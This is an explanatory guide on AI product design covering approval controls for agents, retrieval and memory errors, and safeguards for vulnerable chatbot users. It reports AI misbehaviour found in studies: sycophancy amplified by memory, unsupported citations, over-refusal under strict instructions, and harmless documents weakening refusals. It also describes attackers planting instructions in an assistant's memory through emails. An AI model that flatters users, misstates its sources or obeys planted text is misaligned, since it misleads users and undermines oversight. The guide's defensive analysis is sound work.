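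Auto mode hands a decision to the user after the classifier has blocked the agent several times, so the case is likely to be difficult. The user may also not have looked at the session for hours. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, who often runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. The 1,053 testers were approving commands throughout, so their results don't show how well someone would handle a rare request after a long absence. That person might be less tired of requests but know less about what the agent had been doing.

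*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people regularly do the underlying task without AI and rotate between assisted and unassisted work. These measures use up time the agent was supposed to save, so a company should probably reserve them for work where a missed failure would cause serious damage.

### A rule for choosing

An action should require a person's approval if it is hard to reverse, could do serious damage, comes up rarely, and is something the person can judge. If any of these conditions is missing, another control usually works better.

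If an action is easy to undo, the assistant can carry it out and show the user what it did. If the possible damage is unacceptable, the builder should remove the tool or have software enforce a limit, because reviewers miss too many problems for approval to be enough protection. If the action happens many times a day, the builder can ask for approval of a plan, use an automatic reviewer or limit what the tool can do until it needs no review. If the user can't judge the action, the request should go to someone who can and who doesn't benefit from approving it.

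| Action by the email assistant | Reversible? | Worst result | Frequency | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive a newsletter | Yes | A missed newsletter | Many times a day | Nobody; the user can undo it |
| Reply in an existing thread | No | A wrong date or a leaked detail | Several times a day | The user reads the draft; software fixes the recipient |
| Send a contract to a new address | No | Confidential terms reach a stranger | A few times a month | The user, who sees the full address and the attachment |
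| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until someone pays | A large payment to a fraudster | A few times a year | The accounts department, after phoning the supplier |
| Permanently delete the mailbox | No | Loss of all mail | Almost never | Nobody; the assistant has no such tool |

Anthropic similarly still recommends that people review changes to important live systems themselves. The Nuro engineer also switches back to manual approval when Claude Code comments on other teams' work, because colleagues will read those comments.

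People may not read approval requests even if they get fewer of them, since the testers approved many dangerous commands even early in their sessions. The builder can check whether people read the requests by planting some, as the vendor did. In a trial with employees who have agreed to occasional tests, the assistant could ask to send a contract to an address nobody had mentioned, with the send tool disconnected. The builder would then count how many people refuse, and how many also refuse a similar-looking legitimate request.

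## Supplying documents and memory to the model

A user who approves the email assistant's draft may notice a wrong recipient, but can't tell from the draft that a delivery date is wrong. The builder can prevent many such errors by giving the model the supplier's emails, so that it doesn't have to answer from what it learned in training. Memory helps in the same way by giving the model what the user said in earlier sessions. Documents and memory can also make the remaining errors harder to notice, because a false answer may cite a real source or match what the user already believes.

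### How retrieval works

Suppose the user asks when order 118 will arrive. Many applications answer such questions with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which typically has five steps:

1. Before anyone asks a question, software splits the documents into passages, such as single paragraphs.
2. When the question arrives, a search program looks for matching passages. A keyword search scores them by the words they share with the question. A "dense" search compares lists of numbers that represent meaning, so it can match "arrive" with "delivery".
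3. A ranking program sorts the candidates and keeps the best few, often five.
4. The application adds these passages to the model's input, along with the question and an instruction such as "use only these documents".
5. The model writes an answer and cites the passage that supports each statement.

The model may not receive all the information it needs to answer a question. If splitting a document into chunks separates an order number from a date two paragraphs later, the search may find one without the other.

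Retrieval mainly reduces false answers that come from missing or outdated knowledge. No model learned the date for order 118 in training, so without the email a model can only guess or decline. Retrieval improves accuracy greatly when the search finds the answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five small open-weight models 1,000 harmless questions. The models answered 3.6 to 9.6% correctly without documents and 82.4 to 91.9% when the documents included the answer. When the input mixed distracting passages with limited useful evidence, accuracy was only 20.4 to 33.3%.

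*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested web search on hard questions about law, research, medicine and coding, each with two follow-ups. Search cut the average error rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. Opus's error rate fell from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions but rose slightly on coding questions, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

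### Passages that are relevant but incomplete

If a user asks when order 118 will ship, an email saying it will ship "once the missing part arrives" is relevant but doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google and two universities, formalizes this distinction. It defines a context as sufficient if and only if some answer to the question is plausible given the information in the context. Checking this doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a product can do it during use. But an outdated price list also counts as sufficient context, even if the price it gives is wrong.

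People first labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and passages by whether the passage was sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched 93% of their labels, so Joren and colleagues had it label about 1,450 questions from three public test sets. They then sorted each model's responses into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions (where the model declined to answer).

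The models abstained less often when given retrieved passages. In one comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is intended, since retrieval helped the models answer more questions correctly, but they also gave wrong answers when they could have declined.

*Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) reports the largest increase in wrong answers. Google's Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no passages and 66.1% when given insufficient ones. However, the first percentage seems to cover a whole test set, and the second only the questions for which the passages fell short, which are probably harder. The comparison therefore can't establish how much of the increase the passages caused.

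The results on the 115 hand-labelled questions show a smaller gap for Gemma, though they also compare different questions, and each group is small.

| Model | Wrong, sufficient passages | Wrong, insufficient passages | Abstained, insufficient passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

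All of these models date from 2024. Work from 2026 suggests the problem persists, but instructions can greatly reduce it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that models still generally answer when the context is insufficient, with Olmo as the main exception. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave two models three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims for 71% of the uncovered parts, and the older Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say where it fell short reduced these rates to 0% and 6%, but Llama also began withholding 7% of the answers that the material contained.

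The remaining errors were harder to spot. The models often stated claims more firmly than the source did, for instance by turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. In an email assistant, this kind of error might turn "we hope to deliver on Friday" into "delivery is on Friday". A stricter judge found unsupported additions in 17% of Haiku's answers to covered parts and 19% of Llama's. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, but the sentence is easy to try.

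Telling a model to abstain when it lacks evidence can't protect users from a bad source. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Mohammadi, 2026) replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one, and found that telling small models to abstain worked well when evidence was missing but not when it was misleading. This is unsurprising because a false date in a well-written email, for example, looks like sufficient evidence.

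Gaps in a chain of facts cause a related error. If one email links order 118 to a shipment number and another lists shipment dates without that number, the model may invent the connection. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) found that models confidently filled in missing links from their own memory. The models were also overconfident when given no passages, so retrieval was not the main cause. Retrieving more documents is only a partial remedy, since *IRB* (2026) found that it increased both correct and incorrect answers.

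### When documents stop a model from answering

A strict instruction can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the passages it received. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without passages, under a different instruction. Even with the passages that the search found, it scored about six points lower than with none. In *MuninAI* (2026), adding a fixed set of five documents also lowered accuracy, because the model ended its turn without a final answer on 162 of 199 questions.

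The questions in *In RAG We Trust?* concerned well-known people and things, so the model had relevant knowledge that a strict instruction could stop it from using. It has no such knowledge about order 118, so a strict instruction limits the email assistant very little. It would limit a general research assistant more. That assistant could instead answer from general knowledge and label the answer as unsupported by any document.

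### Documents that weaken refusals

Even harmless documents can make a model more willing to answer dangerous questions. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. Eight models became markedly less safe with the paragraphs. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them.

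Dangerous paragraphs in the documents explained only part of the increase, since 94.7% of the document sets contained no harmful answer. Llama 3 8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time with those sets. GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers rose from 3.6% without documents to 11.4% with safe ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Sometimes a model used safe information harmfully, such as by turning an article about police GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. At other times it added dangerous knowledge of its own, despite being told to use only the documents.

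Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated these causes by testing 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and unrelated documents. Every model was most harmful when the documents included the answer. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, correctly answered 6.4% of the harmful questions without documents and 41.3% with the answer supplied. When the documents were on topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as harmful as they were without documents, or less so. Phi-4 was still slightly more harmful, and Qwen 2.5 clearly more. Unrelated documents produced the safest answers, so longer input alone does not seem to be the cause.

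The newer study therefore supports the general warning but suggests that safe documents are dangerous only with certain models. Both studies mostly tested small or old models. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have broken the providers' terms, so the size of the effect in the best current models is unclear.

When the documents were unrelated to the request, many refusals were only statements that the information was missing. Such a refusal may disappear once someone adds a file that contains the information. Builders should therefore test harmful requests with the product's real documents, particularly if these include material such as a chemical company's safety manuals.

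### Citations that do not support the claim

Web search is better at preventing invented sources than unsupported claims. On Fan and colleagues' research questions, it cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4%. The share of claims that the cited source did not support fell less, from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus 4.5, this share fell further, from 83.9% to 29.5%. Errors remained partly because the models could not open PDF files from the search results, so they cited papers without reading the full text.

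*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) checked citations in research reports by 14 models. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the cited pages supported only 39 to 77% of the claims. A user who clicks a link and sees a relevant page could easily conclude that the claim is true.

More searching reduced the share of claims that were supported. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, that share fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources.

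The figures depend heavily on the method. A language model checked the citations, and the software applied each one to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, some of which may have been unrelated to the source. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports much better results from another benchmark, where citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. A builder should measure how well citations support the answers to the product's own questions, using its own documents.

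### Whether readers check the sources

Citations protect a user only if someone reads them. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. Even with ChatGPT, which had the highest engagement, the students hovered over about 22% of references and clicked about 12%. They still mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. The study had no group without references, so it can't establish that seeing references made people check less.

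*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users, most of whom said they verify answers at least some of the time. People may overestimate how often they do this, or check more when the answer affects them. Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 people, in which showing sources or confidence ratings had only a small effect on how they saw the chatbot. The effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right.

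In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues review, sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources were better at judging the AI's answers, but some over-reliance remained. Citations can therefore increase users' trust in a product even when users don't open them.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways of presenting evidence to people, which were full source texts, selected passages and explanations written by a model. The explanations let people decide quickly but made them less likely to notice errors. This is a reason for the email assistant to show the supplier's own sentence rather than a model's explanation of it.

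### Checking whether the evidence is enough

The application can do some of this checking before the user sees an answer. The simplest method is a gate that uses a second model to judge whether the passages are sufficient and declines to answer if they are not. But the gate would also block any correct answers the first model can give without sufficient passages. Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered 35 to 62% of questions correctly even when the passages were insufficient, sometimes because they already knew the answer and sometimes by lucky guesses.

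The researchers therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct. A simple statistical model predicted the risk of error from these two signals, and the application declined to answer when the risk passed a threshold. In some cases this raised accuracy by 2 to 10% on the questions the application did answer, but the label did not improve results for Gemma on one test set.

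The application can also search again when the retrieved passages lack needed information. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which a checking agent compares the question, the passages and a draft answer, then lists what is missing. If a doctor asks about a patient's medicines, diet and allergic reactions, and the passages cover only the first two, the agent requests a search for terms such as "rashes". The product answered 90.1% of questions correctly on a public test, even when it had to choose among four document collections. Google reports accuracy gains of up to 34% over standard retrieval, but does not say how much slower or more expensive the extra rounds are.

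A further check compares each claim in the finished draft with the passage it cites. Ordinary software can confirm that a quotation appears in the source, but a person or a model still has to judge whether it supports the claim. *EviDial* (2026), a study of models that predict depression from conversations, found that requiring models to provide a decisive quotation before making a prediction did not reduce unsupported predictions. Blocking cases with insufficient evidence did reduce them, but the models then answered far fewer cases, and about 70 to 78% of the remaining correct predictions still lacked support.

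The checker can be wrong too. Fan and colleagues' automated judge agreed with people on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim. Mohammadi tested RAGAS, a common tool for scoring faithfulness to sources, and found that it counted "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement. It marked down all 20 responses in the test, including five that Mohammadi considered clean. A builder who used such a score to improve the assistant could penalise honest answers.

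### What declining to answer costs

Any rule for abstaining gives up some right answers to avoid wrong ones. Two measures describe the exchange:

- coverage = questions answered / questions asked
- selective accuracy = right answers / questions answered

Suppose users ask the email assistant 100 questions, and the builder compares a version that always answers with one that declines the 30 it is least sure about.

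| | Always answers | Declines 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 65 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 5 |
| No answer | 0 | 30 |
| Coverage | 100% | 70% |
| Selective accuracy | 80% | 92.9% |

The second version looks better on accuracy alone, but it has removed 15 right answers along with 15 wrong ones. To choose between them, the builder needs a price for each outcome. Let a right answer save v minutes, a wrong answer cost w minutes and a missing answer cost n minutes:

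- always answering = 80v − 20w
- declining 30 = 65v − 5w − 30n

Declining is better when w is greater than v + 2n. If a right answer saves five minutes (v) and a missing one wastes two (n), declining is better only if a wrong answer wastes more than nine minutes (w). If a wrong delivery date leads to half an hour of phone calls, always answering loses 200 minutes over the 100 questions, while declining saves 115. If the user notices most errors and loses only six minutes per wrong answer, always answering saves 280 minutes and declining saves 235.

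The same assistant can therefore use a strict threshold for payment details and a loose one for finding an old newsletter. The value of n depends on what users do next. If they search the mailbox themselves, n is a few minutes, but if they ask a chatbot that has no access to the emails, the chatbot may invent an answer.

### What memory stores and how errors return

Some products save short facts from a conversation, such as "prefers morning meetings". Others let the agent write its own notes, or load files of standing instructions at the start of each session. With this memory, someone using an email assistant doesn't have to explain again who her regular collaborators are, and an agent can continue a long job the next day. A benchmark can test whether the system recalls such facts, but it can't measure how much time this saves a particular user. A builder can estimate that by comparing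 how often people repeat an instruction with memory on and off.

An error saved in memory returns in later sessions, and so does any instruction that an attacker's email gets the assistant to save. Anthropic warns that attackers gain more places to hide such text as more of an agent's state persists between sessions, and says that classifiers that check the saved state at startup will need to become more common. If the assistant saves a note from an email labeled untrusted, the note should keep that label.

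Honest mistakes can persist in the same way. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 1,600 tasks in which an agent accepts a user's false claim, writes it down and relies on it in a later chat. In the later chat, the agent can't see the original conversation, so nothing indicates that the claim was only the user's opinion.

### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

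Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user rather than be accurate. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested it with conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and moral questions. Using models from five families, they compared three memory systems with leaving the earlier conversation in the model's input. The memory systems increased the rate of sycophancy in every condition, by up to 40%.

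The main cause seemed to be the step that extracts facts. Suppose a user says that her supplier always delivers within a week, and the assistant replies that the last three orders took two weeks. A system that saves snippets only from the user's messages will store her belief and discard the correction. The assistant may later plan around a one-week delivery.

User context increases sycophancy in some models but not others. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) linked stored user profiles to more agreement in several models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was poor at building profiles. User context didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either.

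Other benchmarks identify specific failures to test for. *PersistBench* (2026) distinguishes memories of a user's beliefs, identity and claimed expertise, any of which may lead a model to flatter or defer to the user. It deliberately uses false or extreme views, so its cases are harsher than most people's real profiles. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds cases in which the model confirms a memory that doesn't exist. For example, a user might write "as I told you, they agreed to a discount", and the assistant might accept this despite having no record of it.

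### Expiry, user review and separate memories

A builder can limit bad memory entries by deleting entries after a set time, asking the user to review them, or keeping separate memories for different projects. Few measurements compare these methods in practice, but the way each one works suggests which bad entries it would miss and what the user would lose.

| Measure | What it limits | What it misses | What the user loses |
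|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry after, say, 30 days | How long a planted or outdated entry can do harm | Harm before the deadline, and entries that the agent saves again | Lasting facts, such as a colleague's allergy, which she has to repeat |
| Review before saving | Entries she recognises as wrong or strange | Her own misconceptions, and entries she approves without reading | Time and attention |
| A separate memory for each project | The spread of a bad entry or a private detail to other work | Errors within the same project | Useful links between projects, and facts that apply to all of them |

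Asking users to review what the assistant remembers is the least effective measure against sycophancy, because they are likely to approve notes that record what they already believe. Review works better against entries planted by an attacker, if the assistant asks for it rarely enough that users keep reading the entries. Setting memories to expire is useful for facts that change, such as prices and delivery times. A consultant whose clients compete with one another should have a separate memory for each client.

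The builder can also improve what the system saves. Bensal and colleagues propose three lightweight changes to memory systems. The changed systems were substantially less sycophantic and recalled facts at least as well as the originals. In the supplier example, a better entry would record that the user expects delivery within a week and that the last three orders took two weeks, with the date and source of each statement. But fuller entries keep more of the user's conversations, which the company then has to protect.

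To test whether memory has made the assistant too agreeable, a builder can borrow the design of *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). It puts the same question to a model with no profile, with the user's own profile and with the profile of a very different person. If the assistant accepts a false claim more often with both profiles than with none, having any profile may be the problem. If this happens only with the user's own profile, the builder should look for the entries responsible.

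## Protecting vulnerable users of public chatbots

The user of a public chatbot may be a 13-year-old, a person considering suicide, or someone whose false beliefs grow stronger each time the model agrees with them. The company can identify these users only from the conversation and some account data, whereas the builder of an email assistant usually knows who its users are because an employer has given each of them an account. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, counts at least a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT fuelled users' delusions and contributed to self-harm or suicide.

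### Six possible responses

A product can respond to a worrying conversation in six main ways, and many products combine them.

| Response | What it can prevent | Whom it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The model explaining a method of self-harm | Someone who needed safe advice and now looks for it elsewhere |
| Give limited help | The same, while useful information stays available | Someone who can do harm with general facts |
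| Name a crisis service | A person in crisis not knowing whom to call | Someone who has seen so many needless referrals that she ignores this one |
| Switch to another model | A careless answer from a fast, cheap model | Adults who chose the first model, and anyone the detector misses |
| Alert someone | A crisis that nobody nearby knows about | A child whose parent is the danger |
| Restrict the account | Further harmful use of that account, or a child seeing adult content | Adults wrongly flagged, and the public if the person opens a new account |

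The product can refuse, help, refer the user elsewhere or switch models based on a single message. The company has to make a judgement about the person before it alerts someone or restricts an account, and that judgement usually requires more records and does more damage when it is wrong.

### Refusals and safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether a request was acceptable, then either comply fully or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure of this approach in which o3 fully answered a technical question about igniting a fireworks material from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same information.

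Their alternative, which OpenAI used in GPT-5, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to answer harmless requests directly and to give general guidance when the details would be dangerous. If even general guidance would be unsafe, it declines, explains why and suggests something safer. During reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers, each answer earns:

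reward = helpfulness × safety

The formula multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each from 0 to 1. If someone asks for dangerous instructions, a full answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a total of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The formula therefore favors offering alternatives over only declining. But it can also reward small violations, because a slightly unsafe answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.8 for safety would total 0.72, more than either refusal.

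Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that was otherwise trained the same way. Outside reviewers judged the models' answers to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. In paired comparisons, they found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30% of the time. In automatic grading, the safe-completion model scored as safer on ambiguous requests but slightly less safe on openly malicious ones. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. The automatic helpfulness scores are weaker evidence than the reviewers' choices, because the grading scale always gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

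It is unclear how well these results apply to people in distress. The roughly 9,000 test prompts covered wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, but self-harm is not among the listed topics. One rule might even harm people in distress. That rule requires the model to disengage when a user states a clear intention to hurt others, such as by blowing up a building, even if the information requested is harmless. Disengaging in the same way from someone who has just announced a plan to kill herself could be dangerous. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a better response, in which ChatGPT refuses to give instructions for self-harm but displays local crisis services.

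A builder who rents a model can't train it this way, but can describe the same kinds of response in the system instructions. The builder can also keep the existing rules on what to refuse and improve only the refusals themselves. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to do this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### What people in distress receive

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory responses to distress by 65 to 80%. This reduction is relative, so if 10% of responses had been unsatisfactory before, 2 to 3.5% still would be.

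The newest outside evaluation is less encouraging. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced a set of stricter defaults for users aged 13 to 17 that August. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that campaigns for children's safety online, had already been testing ChatGPT that summer and repeated its tests after the launch. Three psychiatrists chose 201 prompts in advance that warranted a crisis resource, and testers sent them from accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* gives these results:

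| The response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The three-point drop in responses that offered any resource could easily be chance, but the ten-point drop in responses that named a hotline probably isn't. The change in hotline referrals varied greatly by subject. ChatGPT named a hotline for 77% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, down from 88%, and for 3% of prompts about depression, down from 63%. For substance use, the share rose from 4% to 58%. The underlying model may also have changed between July and September, so we can't tell from the tests whether the teen settings caused any of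 these changes.

ChatGPT supplied a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, though none needed one. Before the launch, virtually all its responses to the serious prompts contained a question, often a check on whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards only 13% did. The messages were about half as long, which helps a frightened reader, but they used harder words. On a matched set of prompts, the reading level rose from about eighth grade to tenth.

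Clinicians who reviewed the content judged much of it to be sound, and some of it better than before. For example, ChatGPT refused to help a teenager hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother and told her to see a paediatrician. But referrals declined, which a builder who measured only harmful content would have missed.

Delusions are harder to handle than requests for dangerous information because the person might not ask for anything forbidden. When a tester described a growing pattern of meaningful coincidences, ChatGPT invited her to keep talking about what she was noticing. In another conversation, a tester described hearing voices after four days without sleep, and ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses she preferred. Builders should switch off these feedback requests once they detect a crisis.

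Other chatbots have similar gaps. Common Sense Media (2025) found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but often failed to recognise other conditions. *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens*, a separate Common Sense Media assessment, found that the safer products involved licensed professionals. General chatbots can't easily copy this, because few companies could provide enough professionals for hundreds of millions of people.

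### Switching models in the middle of a conversation

In September 2025, OpenAI said it would soon send some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. These models take longer to answer, but they followed safety rules more consistently in OpenAI's tests. On September 28, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that testing had begun. The system could switch models for a single message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

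Turley described the trigger as "sensitive and emotional topics", which The Decoder noted was much broader than acute distress. Under that description, a novelist writing a funeral scene might get the stricter model. Tech Edition's *OpenAI faces backlash over secret ChatGPT model switching* (2025) describes complaints from paying customers about silent overrides. The complaints were reasonable, because a user who has chosen a model can't judge its answers without knowing that another model wrote some of them. A visible notice would fix that, but it might make a distressed person feel the company has labelled her a problem. Neutral wording, such as the model's name beside each answer, would reduce that risk.

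That December, OpenAI removed the router for free users and subscribers on its $5 plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* gives commercial reasons: reasoning models were slow and expensive, and a person familiar with the matter said the router had reduced the number of daily users. The same change ended the routing of conversations that showed distress. OpenAI justified this by saying its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, performed better on safety tests. The Decoder reports that the new model matched or beat the reasoning models on most of these tests, including those on mental health and emotional reliance.

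If those results hold in real conversations, the switch was no longer needed. But the results are OpenAI's own, and subscribers on the more expensive plans kept the router. A safeguard that depends on a commercial feature can disappear when that feature is removed, so builders should retest the distress cases first.

In March 2026, OpenAI again changed how its default model responds, promising fewer unnecessary dead ends and caveats (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). This should help most users, but any builder who cuts caveats should check that the model still gives crisis referrals.

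### Alerting a parent, a friend or the police

Since May 2026, adults have been able to nominate a friend or relative whom ChatGPT may notify if it detects a serious risk of self-harm. The contact must accept first. When ChatGPT detects such a risk, it tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation. Trained reviewers then decide whether to send a short message, which OpenAI aims to do within an hour. The message gives the general reason but no part of the chat. The feature respects users' choice because they agree to it in advance, but it doesn't help people who have nobody to nominate.

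Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also receive alerts. To find out what triggers one, Common Sense Media created more than a dozen new linked accounts and had testers discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour. No alerts arrived. OpenAI then explained that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. This delay could explain some of the failures, but some accounts had been linked for longer.

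Weeks of broader testing produced four alerts. Two came before the teen settings launched, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other after three days. The two after the launch came within an hour. All four came from accounts with a long history of sensitive conversations, so Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on the severity of one message, though four alerts are too few to establish that.

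More sensitive alerts would help many families but could endanger some children. One test character, a 14-year-old with an abusive father, wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert to her linked parent might have reached him. A builder can reduce this danger by having trained people review alerts and letting those reviewers choose another contact, such as a child protection service.

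Alerting the police involves a similar conflict. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged an account, and the company banned it after human review. The account's owner later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said it had not told the police because it saw no credible and imminent planning. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats*, the shooter got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attack.

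OpenAI has since lowered its threshold and will report a credible, imminent threat even if the user names no target, means or time. It would have reported the first account under the new rule. More reports will also send police to more people who would never have hurt anyone. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a criticism of the company by the law firm Edelson, cites OpenAI's argument that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person. That argument is hard to accept for a shooting that killed eight people, but the rule has to cover every flagged conversation.

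### From guessing ages to storing identity documents

When a company tries to protect children from harmful chatbot content, each fix can create another problem. The company guesses users' ages, but some guesses are wrong, so it offers an identity check to adults mistaken for children. The check creates identity records that someone can steal.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the signals used, including general conversation topics, the time of day and how long the account has existed. The system can move a user into the teen settings even if she gave an adult date of birth. OpenAI acknowledges there that the system is imperfect but gives no error rate.

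The best available figure for how many children the system misses comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of March 2026. It puts the share of minors classed as adults at about 12% at times, which would be about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week. Common Sense Media later sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Testers talked about middle school and eventually said they were 13. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged their age, but the accounts never moved to the teen settings. These accounts were new, so prediction might work better with more history, but a child can easily open a new account too.

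Age prediction can increase children's exposure to riskier content if a company uses it to justify relaxing its rules for everyone classed as an adult, because that group includes children the system has misclassified. OpenAI had planned an adult mode that allowed erotic conversations. Its wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan, partly because minors would get in, and OpenAI postponed it indefinitely in March 2026.

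Age detection can also mistake adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were put in the teen settings and resented having to give more personal details to get out. OpenAI hasn't published how many adults this has happened to. If 900 million adults use ChatGPT each week, mistaking 1% of them for teenagers would affect nine million people.

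When ChatGPT's age prediction began in January 2026, OpenAI promised adults it mistook for minors a quick way to restore full access with a selfie. The company Persona checks their age and may ask for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. Adults who decline can keep using ChatGPT with the teen protections. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after a successful check, so adults who don't want their behaviour analysed can avoid it by giving Persona a selfie or identity document. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI as admitting that asking adults for ID compromises their privacy but calling it "a worthy tradeoff".

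Collecting identity documents to correct mistakes about age can expose users to data breaches, as happened with Discord in October 2025. Discord is a messaging platform, but like chatbot providers it needed a way to correct these mistakes. Hackers got into a customer-support contractor's systems and may have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government identity documents, though the hackers claimed to have more than two million photos. SecurityWeek quotes Discord as saying that the contractor used the photos to review age-related appeals. The hackers also took names, email addresses, billing information and messages. Fortune (2026) reports Discord's position that this was a breach of the contractor, 5CA, and not of Discord.

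In Graham and Wiener's terms, this is a risk transformation, because a measure meant to protect children from harmful content exposes other people, many of them adults, to identity theft.

OpenAI's arrangement limits the damage because OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but never the image, and Persona deletes the image within seven days. If 10,000 people a day verified their age, Persona would hold the documents of at most 70,000 people at once. Without deletion, it would hold those of 3.65 million people after a year. The seven-day limit works only if it applies to every copy. A user whose check fails may email a passport photo to the support team, where it could stay in a ticket for years, so the builder has to trace the appeals process as carefully as the main one.

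### Logs that protect users and expose them

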